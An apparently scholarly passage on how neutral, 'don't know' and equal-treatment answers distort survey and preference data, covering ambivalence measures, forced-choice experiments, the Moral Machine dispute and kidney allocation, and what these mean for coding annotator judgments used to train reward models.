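*A Mixture Model for Middle-category Inflation in Ordered Survey Responses* reports a similar reversal in survey data from countries that had applied to join the EU. Its model has two parts. One uses facts such as how much a person knows about the EU to estimate how likely they are to be informed enough to have a view, and the other estimates the view itself. A standard model, which treats every midpoint answer as a middle opinion, made women appear less supportive of membership than men, while the two-part model made them appear more supportive. The standard model also greatly overstated how much more supportive people are if they discuss politics.

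Researchers using the two-part model don't ask people what they meant but infer it from their other characteristics, so the results can be wrong if they pick the wrong ones. The model performed well in simulations, where the researchers knew the true values. They added enough false midpoint answers to inflate the middle category by about 30%. The standard model's margins of error then almost never contained the true values of two numbers that determine how many people fall into each category. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 did not help, because more data cannot correct a systematic error. The false answers did less damage to the standard model's estimate of how a personal characteristic affects opinion.

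Researchers themselves sometimes place "don't know" answers between approval and disapproval, as a 1990 study of social movements in Western Europe did. The mixture-model researchers reanalysed that study's question on the anti-nuclear movement. Under the standard model, educated people appeared less supportive, but once the researchers separated out the "don't know" answers, education had no significant direct effect.

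Sturgis and colleagues also analysed attitudes to the Commission with and without the hidden don't knows, to see whether these answers had affected their own results. Before they removed them, men had 35% higher odds than women of giving a more satisfied answer. Afterwards, the figure was 20% and no longer statistically significant. They report that interest in politics also stopped mattering, but its estimated effect hardly changed (from 0.12 to 0.11). Removing the answers also shrank the sample from 735 people to 479, which makes any effect harder to detect, so these changes are weaker evidence than the reversal in the EU data.

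People who choose "neither" because they don't know can also distort a simple count. On the Commission, 141 people were satisfied, 282 were dissatisfied and 312 chose "neither". If we leave out the 312, 33% of the remaining people were satisfied. If we count each of the 312 as half satisfied, the figure rises to 40%. But only about 56 of them held a middle opinion, and counting only those 56 as half satisfied gives 35%. Most of the rise from 33% to 40% therefore came from people who had no view of the Commission.

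Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping the midpoint for people who hold a middle opinion, and asking everyone who chooses it whether they have an opinion. In one of the American surveys, three questions took 56.6 seconds with a follow-up for people at the midpoint and 48.3 seconds without it. *Satisfied With Your Satisfaction Scale?* advises against two-step questions about satisfaction because they take longer and were no more valid than an ordinary scale. But it tested how well such questions measure satisfaction, whereas the British follow-up separates people who have an opinion from people who don't. Sturgis and colleagues also suggest that a midpoint label that fits only people with a middle opinion might do this without a second question, but they did not test the idea.

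## Experiments on people who are torn, not indifferent

The follow-up question in the British survey separated people with no opinion from people with an opinion "right in the middle", but it did not separate people who were indifferent from people who were torn. A pollster who only wants to know how the country divides can perhaps ignore this difference. It matters more when a designer removes the neutral option or turns it into a number, because torn and indifferent people behave differently when they have to choose.

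### Measuring mixed feelings

In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed measuring ambivalence by asking about good and bad points separately. Respondents first rate how positive the good side of something is while ignoring the bad side (P), and then rate the bad side while ignoring the good one (N). Kaplan's measure of ambivalence is the total strength of feeling minus the imbalance:

ambivalence = (P + N) − |P − N|

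Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, point out that this is just twice the smaller of the two ratings. The stronger side has no effect on the result, which is odd, since a person with one dominant feeling should be less torn than a person whose feelings are balanced. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published an alternative in 1995, usually called the Griffin formula, in which imbalance counts for more:

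ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Suppose four people rate a household robot.

| | P | N | Balance (P − N) | Kaplan | Griffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly cares | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mild feelings both ways | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Strong feelings both ways | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mostly in favour | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |

The first three people would all mark the midpoint of an ordinary scale, although the third is five times as ambivalent as the first on the Griffin formula. Kaplan's formula gives the person who is mostly in favour the same score as the one with mild feelings both ways, while the Griffin formula gives them very different scores.

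Neither formula predicts very well how torn people say they feel. Thompson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 for the Griffin formula and 0.32 for Kaplan's, so the better one accounts for only about 16% of the variation between people. Priester and Petty suggest this is partly because the first few conflicting reactions add more to the feeling of conflict than later ones do. People can also feel torn without having any conflicting reactions. Someone who knows a single good thing about a product may suspect that it has drawbacks she hasn't heard of. Both formulas rightly give her a low score, since she is only short of information, but she might still tell an interviewer that her feelings are mixed.

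### What torn people do when the neutral option disappears

Half-vote coding would be harmless if everyone who lost the neutral option picked a side at random. Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) ran six studies of consumers' judgments in *Coping with Ambivalence* and found that removing the neutral answer changed judgments of options with strong good and strong bad features more than judgments of options that were average in every respect.

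Many people would give a middling rating both to a flat with a wonderful view and constant traffic noise and to a flat that is ordinary in both respects. If the scale has no midpoint, people who find the ordinary flat neither good nor bad have no reason to go up instead of down, so their ratings should roughly balance out. People who love the view and hate the noise have a reason to go each way and must decide which to act on. If most of them act on the same one, the average rating moves.

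Without a neutral option, people in the studies tended to favour whichever option was better on the more important attribute, and they became more averse to risk. These effects varied with how much a person enjoys thinking and how well she tolerates ambiguity, so two equally torn people may resolve the same conflict differently.

In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Dhar and Simonson (2003) let consumers decline to choose any of the products. The products that lost the largest fraction of their buyers were those that offer an easy way out of a hard choice, such as a mid-priced camera between a cheap one and an expensive one, or a product that is average on every attribute. If the people who declined would otherwise have chosen products in the same proportions as everyone else, each product should have lost the same fraction.

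To illustrate with made-up numbers, when 100 shoppers must buy a camera, 25 choose the cheap one, 50 the mid-priced one and 25 the expensive one. When they may also buy nothing, 30 do so, and the counts fall to 20, 30 and 20. The mid-priced camera loses 20 buyers who had chosen it only because they had to buy something, and its share among those who still buy a camera falls from 50% to 43%.

The same thing could happen with two chatbot replies. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 36 pick reply A, 24 pick the more cautious reply B, and 40 press "neutral". Reply A's share is 60% if the developer drops the neutral answers and 56% if each counts as half a vote for each reply. If the 40 are indifferent, a forced choice would also give A about 56%. But if they are torn, and 30 of them choose the cautious reply when they have to pick, A loses with 46%.

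If a torn shopper really must leave with a camera, it is reasonable to treat her forced choice as the correct result, since it reveals which consideration matters most to her. This is less convincing for an annotator, because a reward model trained on her choice would learn that people prefer cautious replies, when she chose caution only to escape the conflict. These experiments concerned consumer goods, and people may escape moral conflicts in other ways. Still, the experiments are good evidence against assuming that reluctant choosers cancel out.

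Declining to choose doesn't prove that a person is torn. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) reports seven studies on when people put off a purchase. People did so more often when the alternatives were close in overall attractiveness, and the results did not fit the idea that difficult trade-offs were the cause. Two nearly identical kettles can be close in attractiveness, and so can two very different holidays. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change one of the options and ask again.

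### The small-improvement test

If A and B are equally good, then anything better than A is also better than B. Researchers can use this to test whether someone who can't decide between A and B finds them equally good. They improve A slightly to make A+ and check that the person prefers A+ to A. If the person still can't choose between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal for them.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise a theory by the economist Robert Aumann in which a torn person has several ways of valuing things, and prefers A to B only if A comes out ahead on all of them. Suppose the annotator who is torn between the two replies about the mother with dementia gives reply A 9 points for compassion and 3 for respecting the promise, and gives reply B 3 and 9. She is sure that compassion should have between 40% and 60% of the weight, but can't be more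 exact.

| Weight on compassion | Reply A | Reply B | Reply A with phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

Adding a respite-care service's phone number to reply A raises its score by half a point at every weight, so she prefers the new version to the old one. She still can't choose between A and B, because B is still ahead at 40%. Only an improvement of more than 1.2 points would put A ahead at every weight. Half-vote coding would push the two original replies to equal scores. If the phone number then added half a point of reward, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict a 62% chance that she picks A, although she is as undecided as before.

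The size of the improvement also matters because people often fail to notice small differences, as with the thousand cups of coffee, and so can fail the test without being torn. Suppose somebody notices only differences of at least 1 point, and that A is worth 5 to her, B 5.6 and A+ 6.2. She prefers A+ to A, because they are 1.2 points apart, but she can't tell B from either of them. She fails the test even though she has an exact value for each option. An improvement of 2 points or more would rule out this explanation, because A+ would then be noticeably better than any option she couldn't tell from A. Researchers should therefore try several sizes of improvement, including some too large to overlook.

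### Whether "neither" leaves a fourth relation

Philosophers have argued for decades about how two things are related when the test has ruled out "better", "worse" and "equal". A common answer is that they cannot be compared, but Ruth Chang disagrees. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative artist. Neither seems to have been, and making Michelangelo slightly more creative would not settle the question. Chang thinks the two are still comparable, because we can easily compare Mozart with a very bad painter, whom she calls Talentlessi.

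Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imagined bad painter. Chang imagines a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the one before, that leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one such small step could make a painter incomparable with Mozart. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Chang calls this fourth relation parity and says that the two are "on a par".

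The step-by-step argument resembles a puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Most of us conclude that "heap" is vague, not that a single grain is a heap. John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), argues that "better than" is vague in the same way. Some painters fall between those who are clearly less creative than Mozart and any who are clearly more creative, and for them neither description is definitely true. Michelangelo is one of these painters, and would still be one if he were slightly more creative. On this view, we don't need a fourth relation.

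Chang replies that the two cases call for different behaviour. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing of substance is left to settle. But someone torn between two careers would not feel that a stipulation or a coin flip had settled which to take. That seems right about how hard choices feel, but a defender of the vagueness view can explain the unease just as well by saying that more depends on a career than on a word.

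For someone collecting judgments, the more important dispute is over whether there is a correct ranking that the chooser merely doesn't know. If there is, a forced guess may be slightly better than chance, and many guesses together could reveal the ranking. If the options are on a par, there is no ranking to reveal, and a majority among torn people may show only which way out of a hard choice is most popular. If it is vague which option is better, there is no definite ranking to reveal either. On all of these views, it is a mistake to record the pair as equal.

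### Indecision when money is at stake

People can say "I can't decide" without losing anything, so economists have looked for people who will give something up to avoid deciding. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, built the small-improvement test into such an experiment. Participants considered a lottery and a fixed sum of cash. They could commit to the lottery with slightly higher prizes, commit to a slightly larger sum of cash, or wait a week and choose between the original two.

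An indifferent person should commit to one of the two options, because she gets the bonus and loses nothing. Someone who knows which option she wants should also commit. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted people as undecided if they preferred postponing the choice to taking either option with the bonus, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". The weakness of the design is that postponing gives people another week, so someone with a clear preference today may give up the bonus because she expects to feel differently or know more about her finances by then.

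In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) removed the delay and offered a random choice instead. Participants saw a series of pairs, each made up of a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. Both could pay the same two amounts. Participants could take either one or let a randomising device decide. An indifferent person might use the device once, at the pair where the known odds make the lottery exactly as good as the bet. As soon as the lottery's odds improve, she should take the lottery. But about half of the participants chose the device more than once.

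Some of them may have liked the randomness itself. Mixing a bet on unknown odds with another option can reduce the uncertainty, and then the mixture is worth more than either part. A second experiment therefore tested whether people would pay a small amount for it. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, report that among those who chose the device more than once, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. The people who never paid fit a model of incomplete preferences, whereas those who always paid seem to have wanted the randomness. If the proportions are similar in both experiments, around a quarter of all participants were undecided in the relevant sense. (People who flip a coin between two patients may also want the coin for its own sake, because it is fair.)

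### Whether forced answers are less consistent

Costa-Gomes and colleagues used ordinary goods instead of bets. Students at the University of St Andrews chose from 26 sets of two to five similarly priced headsets, which differed in features such as brand and wireless connection. One group had to choose every time. The other group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. One in four participants won a headset, so the choices had consequences.

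About a third of the people who were free to defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the sets. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before their final decision, so deferring might have been a sensible way to get more information. Participants in the second experiment could not try them on, and they deferred about as often.

The researchers then counted contradictions, such as choosing headset X when Y was available and later choosing Y when X was available. Among people who could defer, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% in the forced group. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who choose at random. These simulated people would almost never be consistent across all 26 sets, but they would be consistent about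 10% of the time across only the sets where people in the deferring group chose a headset. Subtracting these chance rates leaves 61% for the group that could defer and 57% for the forced group, a gap of 4 points instead of 14.

The effect on indecisive people is more striking. Everyone filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I delay deciding".

| | Never contradicted themselves: forced | Never contradicted themselves: free to defer |
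|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Decisive people were about as consistent when forced to choose as when free to defer, but indecisive people were far less consistent when forced. We would expect this if forcing a choice reduces consistency mainly when people are torn. Part of the difference may again come from indecisive people making fewer choices when they could defer.

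Another experiment, run in Alicante with lotteries, used only pairs, which makes it closer to AI annotation. Consistency did not differ significantly overall between forced and free choice, although the people who deferred were more consistent than everyone else. Some evidence also suggests that practice helps. In the headset experiments, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new set in the forced group, as if people were working out what they wanted while they chose.

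Even when deferring a choice costs money, people can do it for reasons other than indecision. In the first headset experiment, 58 people deferred when only one headset was available. The researchers excluded them because someone comparing headsets has no reason to pay to postpone a choice with one option. These participants may have misunderstood the rules or wanted to put off the task.

### Separate buttons for "the same" and "I don't know"

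Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 American participants to compare pairs of gambles on whether the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, say that they ranked the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

The payment scheme gave people a reason to distinguish between the two neutral answers. Participants knew that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a new comparison. The algorithm learned from comparisons marked "the same" and ignored those marked "I don't know", so a participant who was unsure could protect herself from a bad prediction by saying so. Christiano and colleagues made the same distinction in their robot experiments, where they kept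 comparisons marked "equally good" and left out those marked "cannot compare".

People seem to have understood the difference between "the same" and "I don't know". When the two gambles were identical, almost everyone answered "the same". They tended to answer "I don't know" when the gambles were very different from each other. They also took longest over these comparisons, which is hard to explain as satisficing.

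Thirty-nine percent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. Across all participants and comparisons, "I don't know" made up 2 to 3% of answers and "the same" about 4.5%. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice is a fairly good approximation for gambles this simple. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of participants who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Two long replies to a moral question are more complex still, so the low rates for simple gambles are probably a poor guide to how often annotators are torn.

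More information would not have helped most of these people. Of the participants who felt certain about how likely a verb was, 36% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who felt uncertain. When the researchers told another group the odds, the share who said it hardly changed. The difficulty seems to be that people don't know how much risk they want to take.

The same participants also judged every pair with only two answers allowed, and their rankings became less coherent. They were far more likely to rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Answers that would otherwise have been "the same" or "I don't know" account for about a third of these cases, so most of the incoherence came from something else.

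Some indecision also stayed hidden when people were free to admit it. Almost all participants (95%) reversed at least one preference, ranking one gamble higher when the neutral answers were available and then choosing the other when they weren't. Ordinary mistakes could explain many of these reversals, but the reversals were most frequent in the comparisons where other participants had said "I don't know". If AI annotation works the same way, a developer who deletes one annotator's "I don't know" but keeps everyone else's answers to that pair keeps some of the least stable judgments in the data.

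## The Moral Machine and the missing option to treat people equally

The participants who answered "I don't know" about two gambles had trouble ranking them, but someone who won't say whether a self-driving car should kill a man or a woman may be sure that the car should ignore gender. The Moral Machine, the largest experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars, gave its participants no direct way to express this view, and its designers and their critics disagree about how much that matters.

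### Forty million choices between two crashes

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. It shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. They cannot answer that the two outcomes are equal or that they would rather not decide. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these forced choices from 233 countries and territories.

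The software builds the groups from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a homeless person, a female executive and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test six features of the victims, twice each: whether they are human, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. An age dilemma, for example, sets younger people against the same number of older ones. The software also randomly varies which group is in the car's path, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

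Visitors never rated a feature on its own during these dilemmas, so the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature counted from many choices between bundles of features. The weight of age is the difference between how often visitors spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one. The younger group was in the car's path in some dilemmas, but the older group was in just as many, so over millions of choices the other features cancel out. As Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, this assumes that people's answers don't depend on when a dilemma comes up or on which side of the screen an outcome appears.

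For age, the difference was 0.49. Visitors always spared exactly one group, so the two frequencies add up to 1, and the younger group was spared in about 75% of choices. The last column of the table gives the other percentages, calculated the same way.

| Visitors tended to spare | Rather than | Weight | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Larger groups | Smaller groups | 0.51 | 76% |
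| Younger people | Older people | 0.49 | 75% |
| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 | 68% |
| People of higher status | People of lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit people | Unfit people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women | Men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| People the car would hit only by swerving | People in the car's path | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. They did not think policymakers had to follow the public, but they warned of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. They also pointed out that one of the three preferences, saving the young, conflicts with the advice of a German ethics commission, which in 2017 rejected any distinction by personal features such as age.

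### Adding "treat them equally"

Bigman and Gray argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because it didn't let people choose equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program self-driving cars, with each question about one difference between the possible victims. A randomly selected 1,129 people had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

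When people had to pick a side, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports the age results from the study's supplementary tables. The share who saved children over elderly people fell from 96.1% to 22.2% when equal treatment was an option, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of lives.

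This is a split-ballot experiment, and its effect is far larger than any that Schuman and Presser found when they added a middle answer to political questions. It also shows how people who want equal treatment vote when that option is missing. At most 2.1% of the second group wanted to save women, but 87.7% of the first group chose to save them, so most of those votes must have come from people who would have preferred equal treatment. Between 87% and 90% of those who preferred equal treatment must have chosen to save women, far from the even split that half-vote coding assumes.

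If a developer trained a reward model on the forced answers, the Bradley-Terry formula would fit a reward gap of almost 2 in favour of saving women. Half-vote coding would put the gap within 0.05 of zero, and dropping the neutral answers would leave about 26 of the 1,223 people. Of these methods, half-vote coding comes closest to what people asked for, although it is wrong about how they vote when they have to choose. A slight preference, or the old rule about women and children first, may be enough to decide a forced choice when the question gives people no other basis for choosing. This may also explain why the majority for women was much smaller (56%) on the Moral Machine, where visitors could decide on other grounds.

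Bigman and Gray illustrate the danger with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If visitors had to choose between black and white pedestrians, their combined choices might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean they wanted cars on the road to act on that bias.

Bigman and Gray tested this kind of wish more directly by asking 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. People who were indifferent between saving a man and saving a woman would have no reason to object to a car that chose by gender, so this result suggests that many respondents hold a view about what cars may take into account. However, this was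 also a forced choice, so someone who would favour children but not executives had to accept or reject the second car as a whole.

### Where the word "kill" went

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who designed the Moral Machine, responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They agree that the way researchers measure these preferences can affect the results, and that Moral Machine participants could not explicitly ask for equality. But they think Bigman and Gray's wording made equality too attractive, because the first two answers both involved killing someone while the third only mentioned treating people equally. They suggest that an equally accurate third answer would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

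Bigman and Gray anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third answer was to decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). For age, Paulo and colleagues report 61.1%. The exception was legal status, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who were crossing legally. This may be because jaywalkers are partly responsible for the danger, while people aren't responsible for their age or gender.

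Awad and colleagues compared the two studies and found that, on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the new wording. They take this as evidence of a framing effect, since the new wording was still milder than "indiscriminately kill". The wording probably mattered, but some of the drop may come from the change of participants. The first study used samples that roughly matched the American and British populations, while the second recruited Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

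Answers to the question about numbers suggest that the first wording was unclear as well as flattering. According to Paulo and colleagues, 39.7% of people in the first study wanted the car to treat many lives and few lives equally. If this meant tossing a coin, the larger group would die half the time, yet only 0.3% said the car should save fewer people. Some participants may have meant that every life counts the same, which is a common reason for saving the larger group. With the new wording, the share choosing equal treatment fell to 17.9%, and 81.6% wanted to save more lives.

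### Ignoring age without a button for it

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could express a belief in equality through their choices. Every dilemma involved at least two features, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could ignore it when choosing, for example by always letting the car stay on course. They claim that if millions of people had done this, age would have had no weight and ranked last among the nine features.

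That would be true only if nearly everybody had done it, or if the remaining visitors had been evenly divided between young and old. Imagine 100 visitors, of whom 49 always save the younger group and 51 always let the car stay on course. The younger group is in the car's path half the time, so the 51 spare it in half of their choices. The younger group then survives in 74.5% of cases, which gives a weight of 0.49. The Moral Machine found the same weight, but most of these imaginary visitors want the car to ignore age.

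In effect, conjoint analysis gives everyone who ignores a feature half a vote for each side. The resulting weight fairly summarizes which side is ahead and by how much, but it can't show how many people reject the comparison.

The two research teams may therefore disagree less about age than it seems. If the participants in Bigman and Gray's second study had answered the Moral Machine according to their stated views, the 38.8% who favoured the young would have produced a weight of about 0.39. The actual weight of 0.49 is not much higher, considering how different the samples and questions were. The gap is larger for social status. Since 84.7% wanted the car to ignore status, its weight would have been 0.15 at most, less than half of the actual 0.35. When choosing between particular victims, people seem to have departed from the rule they would endorse on status.

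Awad and colleagues leave open what explains such differences. The two methods may measure the same stable preferences in different ways, or people may have several inconsistent preferences that have not yet settled.

### Sliders that did not start in the middle

The reply also presents new evidence from nine sliders, one for each feature, shown after 13 dilemmas to visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could move it towards the lives they wanted to save. Someone who wanted the car to treat both equally could leave it at the midpoint, which had no label, and the word "kill" did not appear.

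Awad and colleagues report the final slider positions for 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally stayed strong, and the most common position on those sliders was not the midpoint. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, which also had small weights in the dilemmas. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly differed only on social status, where visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas had revealed a bias that these people would not want a car to act on.

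The sliders had a neutral midpoint but did not start there. The software placed each one at a rough estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the dilemmas she had just completed, so the age slider must have started nearer the baby for many visitors. To choose equality, they had to move it away from a position that seemed to describe them, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people were reluctant to contradict their earlier choices. The strong preference for the young on the sliders is therefore not clear evidence that Bigman and Gray's 77.3% was mostly a product of friendly wording.

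The estimates were also unreliable. A session contained only two dilemmas designed to test age, so a visitor who ignored age would still save the younger group in both about one time in four. Her slider could then end up near the baby by chance.

Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis for each slider with only the people who had moved it, to deal with those who simply left the sliders alone. They call this a stronger test, and the pattern was the same. But people who moved a slider may still have stopped short of where they would have put it without a suggestion. The restriction also excludes visitors who wanted equality and whose slider already stood in the middle, since they had no reason to move it. This could affect many people, since about two-thirds of the 585,531 visitors left the least-used slider where it was.

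It is also unclear what people thought the sliders were for. According to the reply, people used the sliders to express how important a feature should be. But the original paper by Awad and colleagues describes them as a way for visitors to report the "self-perceived importance" of each feature in their own decisions. A visitor who had saved every child could truthfully report that age had mattered in her decisions and still think carmakers should ignore it.

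*Moral Machine* (Awad, 2017) describes a results page that showed each visitor's position on every feature beside the average visitor's. The website randomly offered the survey before or after this page, so half of the visitors could also have seen the average before answering. Comparing the two halves would show whether seeing it influenced their answers, but the reply does not separate the two groups.

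The starting positions don't fully explain the results, though. Social status and crossing legally both had a weight of 0.35 in the dilemmas, so their sliders should have started about equally far from the middle on average. But people mostly moved the status slider to the midpoint and kept their preference for people who obey the law. They were evidently willing to change a starting position when they disagreed with it strongly enough.

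The sliders are therefore good evidence that people consider age a more acceptable basis than status for choosing whom to spare. They are weak evidence of how many people want the car to ignore age, because the starting positions, the unclear purpose and the excluded visitors could all make equality look less popular than it is. Starting the sliders at random positions would avoid the worst of these problems.

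### Replacing "equally" with a rule

A carmaker who learned that 98% of people want equal treatment for men and women still wouldn't know what to program, because "treat them equally" does not determine whom the car should hit if it must hit one of them. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) propose separating two questions that the word "equally" combines. They borrow a definition from the philosopher Bernard Gert and call a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration, such as the victims' gender, does not influence it. Impartiality rules out some ways of deciding, but the car also needs a rule for what to do.

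The car could treat people impartially by choosing at random, staying on course whoever is in the way, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. These rules are not equally fair in every sense. If a woman is in the car's path and the car stays on course, the choice ignores her gender, but she has no chance of survival while the man beside the road is safe. A random choice gives both the same chance, but it also gives a group of three people no better chance than one person.

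Paulo and colleagues tested these rules with 102 participants. Each participant judged three dilemmas, between a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. They judged each dilemma three times, with a different rule as the third answer option each time. The researchers spelled out the consequences, explaining for instance that with alternation the car would sometimes run over and kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

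Participants chose the impartial answer in 76% of cases when the rule was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Their answers varied even more by dilemma. Averaged over the three rules, 90% chose impartiality in the gender dilemma and 74% in the status dilemma, but only 41% did in the age dilemma, where the other 59% wanted to save the child.

The same people judged all three rules, so the differences between the rules can't come from differences between samples. But it is hard to tell why inaction was popular. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like it because nobody deliberately decides to kill. If so, some who chose it may care more about not intervening than about impartiality, like Mancini's participants who did not want to disturb the natural order.

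Some people seem to favour random choice for its own sake. In 2021, De Freitas and Cikara found that people were less outraged by cars that killed members of a social group at random than by cars that killed them deliberately, even when the deliberate choice spared the group they favoured. Paulo and colleagues think that people are drawn to the impartiality of a random choice and would accept other impartial rules too. Their own results fit this, since random choice was less popular than inaction. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports a survey of 330 people in which slightly more preferred decisions based on ethical rules, although random choice came out as the most just and morally right.

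Some people want a random choice even when one outcome is clearly worse. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, had students in Germany decide whether one participant or two others would lose the money they had just earned. The students could also leave the decision to a random draw. When the money was real, 46% of the 50 students who decided chose the draw, compared with 35% of 52 when the choice was hypothetical, a difference that could be due to chance in such small groups. Among 389 Americans who judged a car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two, 31% chose the draw. (It was more popular still in a case about two hospital patients, at 51%.)

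These people can hardly have thought that one death and two deaths were equally bad, but half-vote coding would still record their answer as a tie between the two outcomes. They may have objected to deliberately choosing a victim, or they may have wanted to avoid the decision. Bodenschatz and colleagues argue against the second explanation because half of a separate group of 72 students rated the random draw in the money experiment as the most moral choice. This shows that many people consider the draw a moral position. But those 72 students had not made the decision themselves, so their ratings can't establish why others chose the draw.

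German law takes a similar position. Under the 2021 act on autonomous driving, which Paulo and colleagues quote in their earlier chapter, a car that cannot avoid harming someone must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Someone who chooses equal treatment on a survey may want the same rule. She has answered the question, so recording her as undecided would be a mistake.

How many people choose this answer still depends on how researchers phrase it, at least when the issue is age.

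| Third answer | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering the feature | 93% | 61% |
| Follow a stated rule (average of three) | 90% | 41% |

The samples differ from row to row, and Paulo and colleagues warn that their results on age are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Still, large majorities want the car to ignore gender under every wording. On age, most people choose equal treatment when that option is worded as an appealing principle, but most choose to save the child when it is worded as a rule for how the car will choose its victim.

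## Kidney allocation with a "flip a coin" answer

In the studies of self-driving cars, a random choice was one of several impartial rules. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues made it the only alternative to choosing which of two patients gets the only available kidney. The patient who doesn't get it stays on dialysis and will probably die within a year. American participants from Mechanical Turk saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption before the diagnosis. Some had to choose a patient, while others could also answer "flip a coin". The researchers treat a coin vote as a wish not to decide, although some participants may have wanted the coin because it is fair.

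### What the coin did to the vote

In the first study, 62 people with the option to flip a coin and 60 people without it judged the same 15 pairs of patients. In every pair, the same patient got more votes in both groups. The table shows the total votes for these majority patients and for the minority patients.

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin offered | 581 | 74 | 275 |
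| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | not offered |

In the group that could choose to flip a coin, 30% of the answers were coin flips. How strongly people seem to favour the majority patients depends on how we treat these answers.

| Method | Calculation | Share for the majority patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the coin votes | 581 of 655 | 88.7% |
| Half-vote coding | 718.5 of 930 | 77.3% |
| Forced choice | 751 of 900 | 83.4% |

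If coin voters would split like everyone else when forced to choose, the forced group should have given the majority patients about 88.7% of its votes. If they would pick at random, the expected share is about 77.3%. The actual result is roughly halfway between, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both assumptions (p < 0.01 for each). Their test treats all votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

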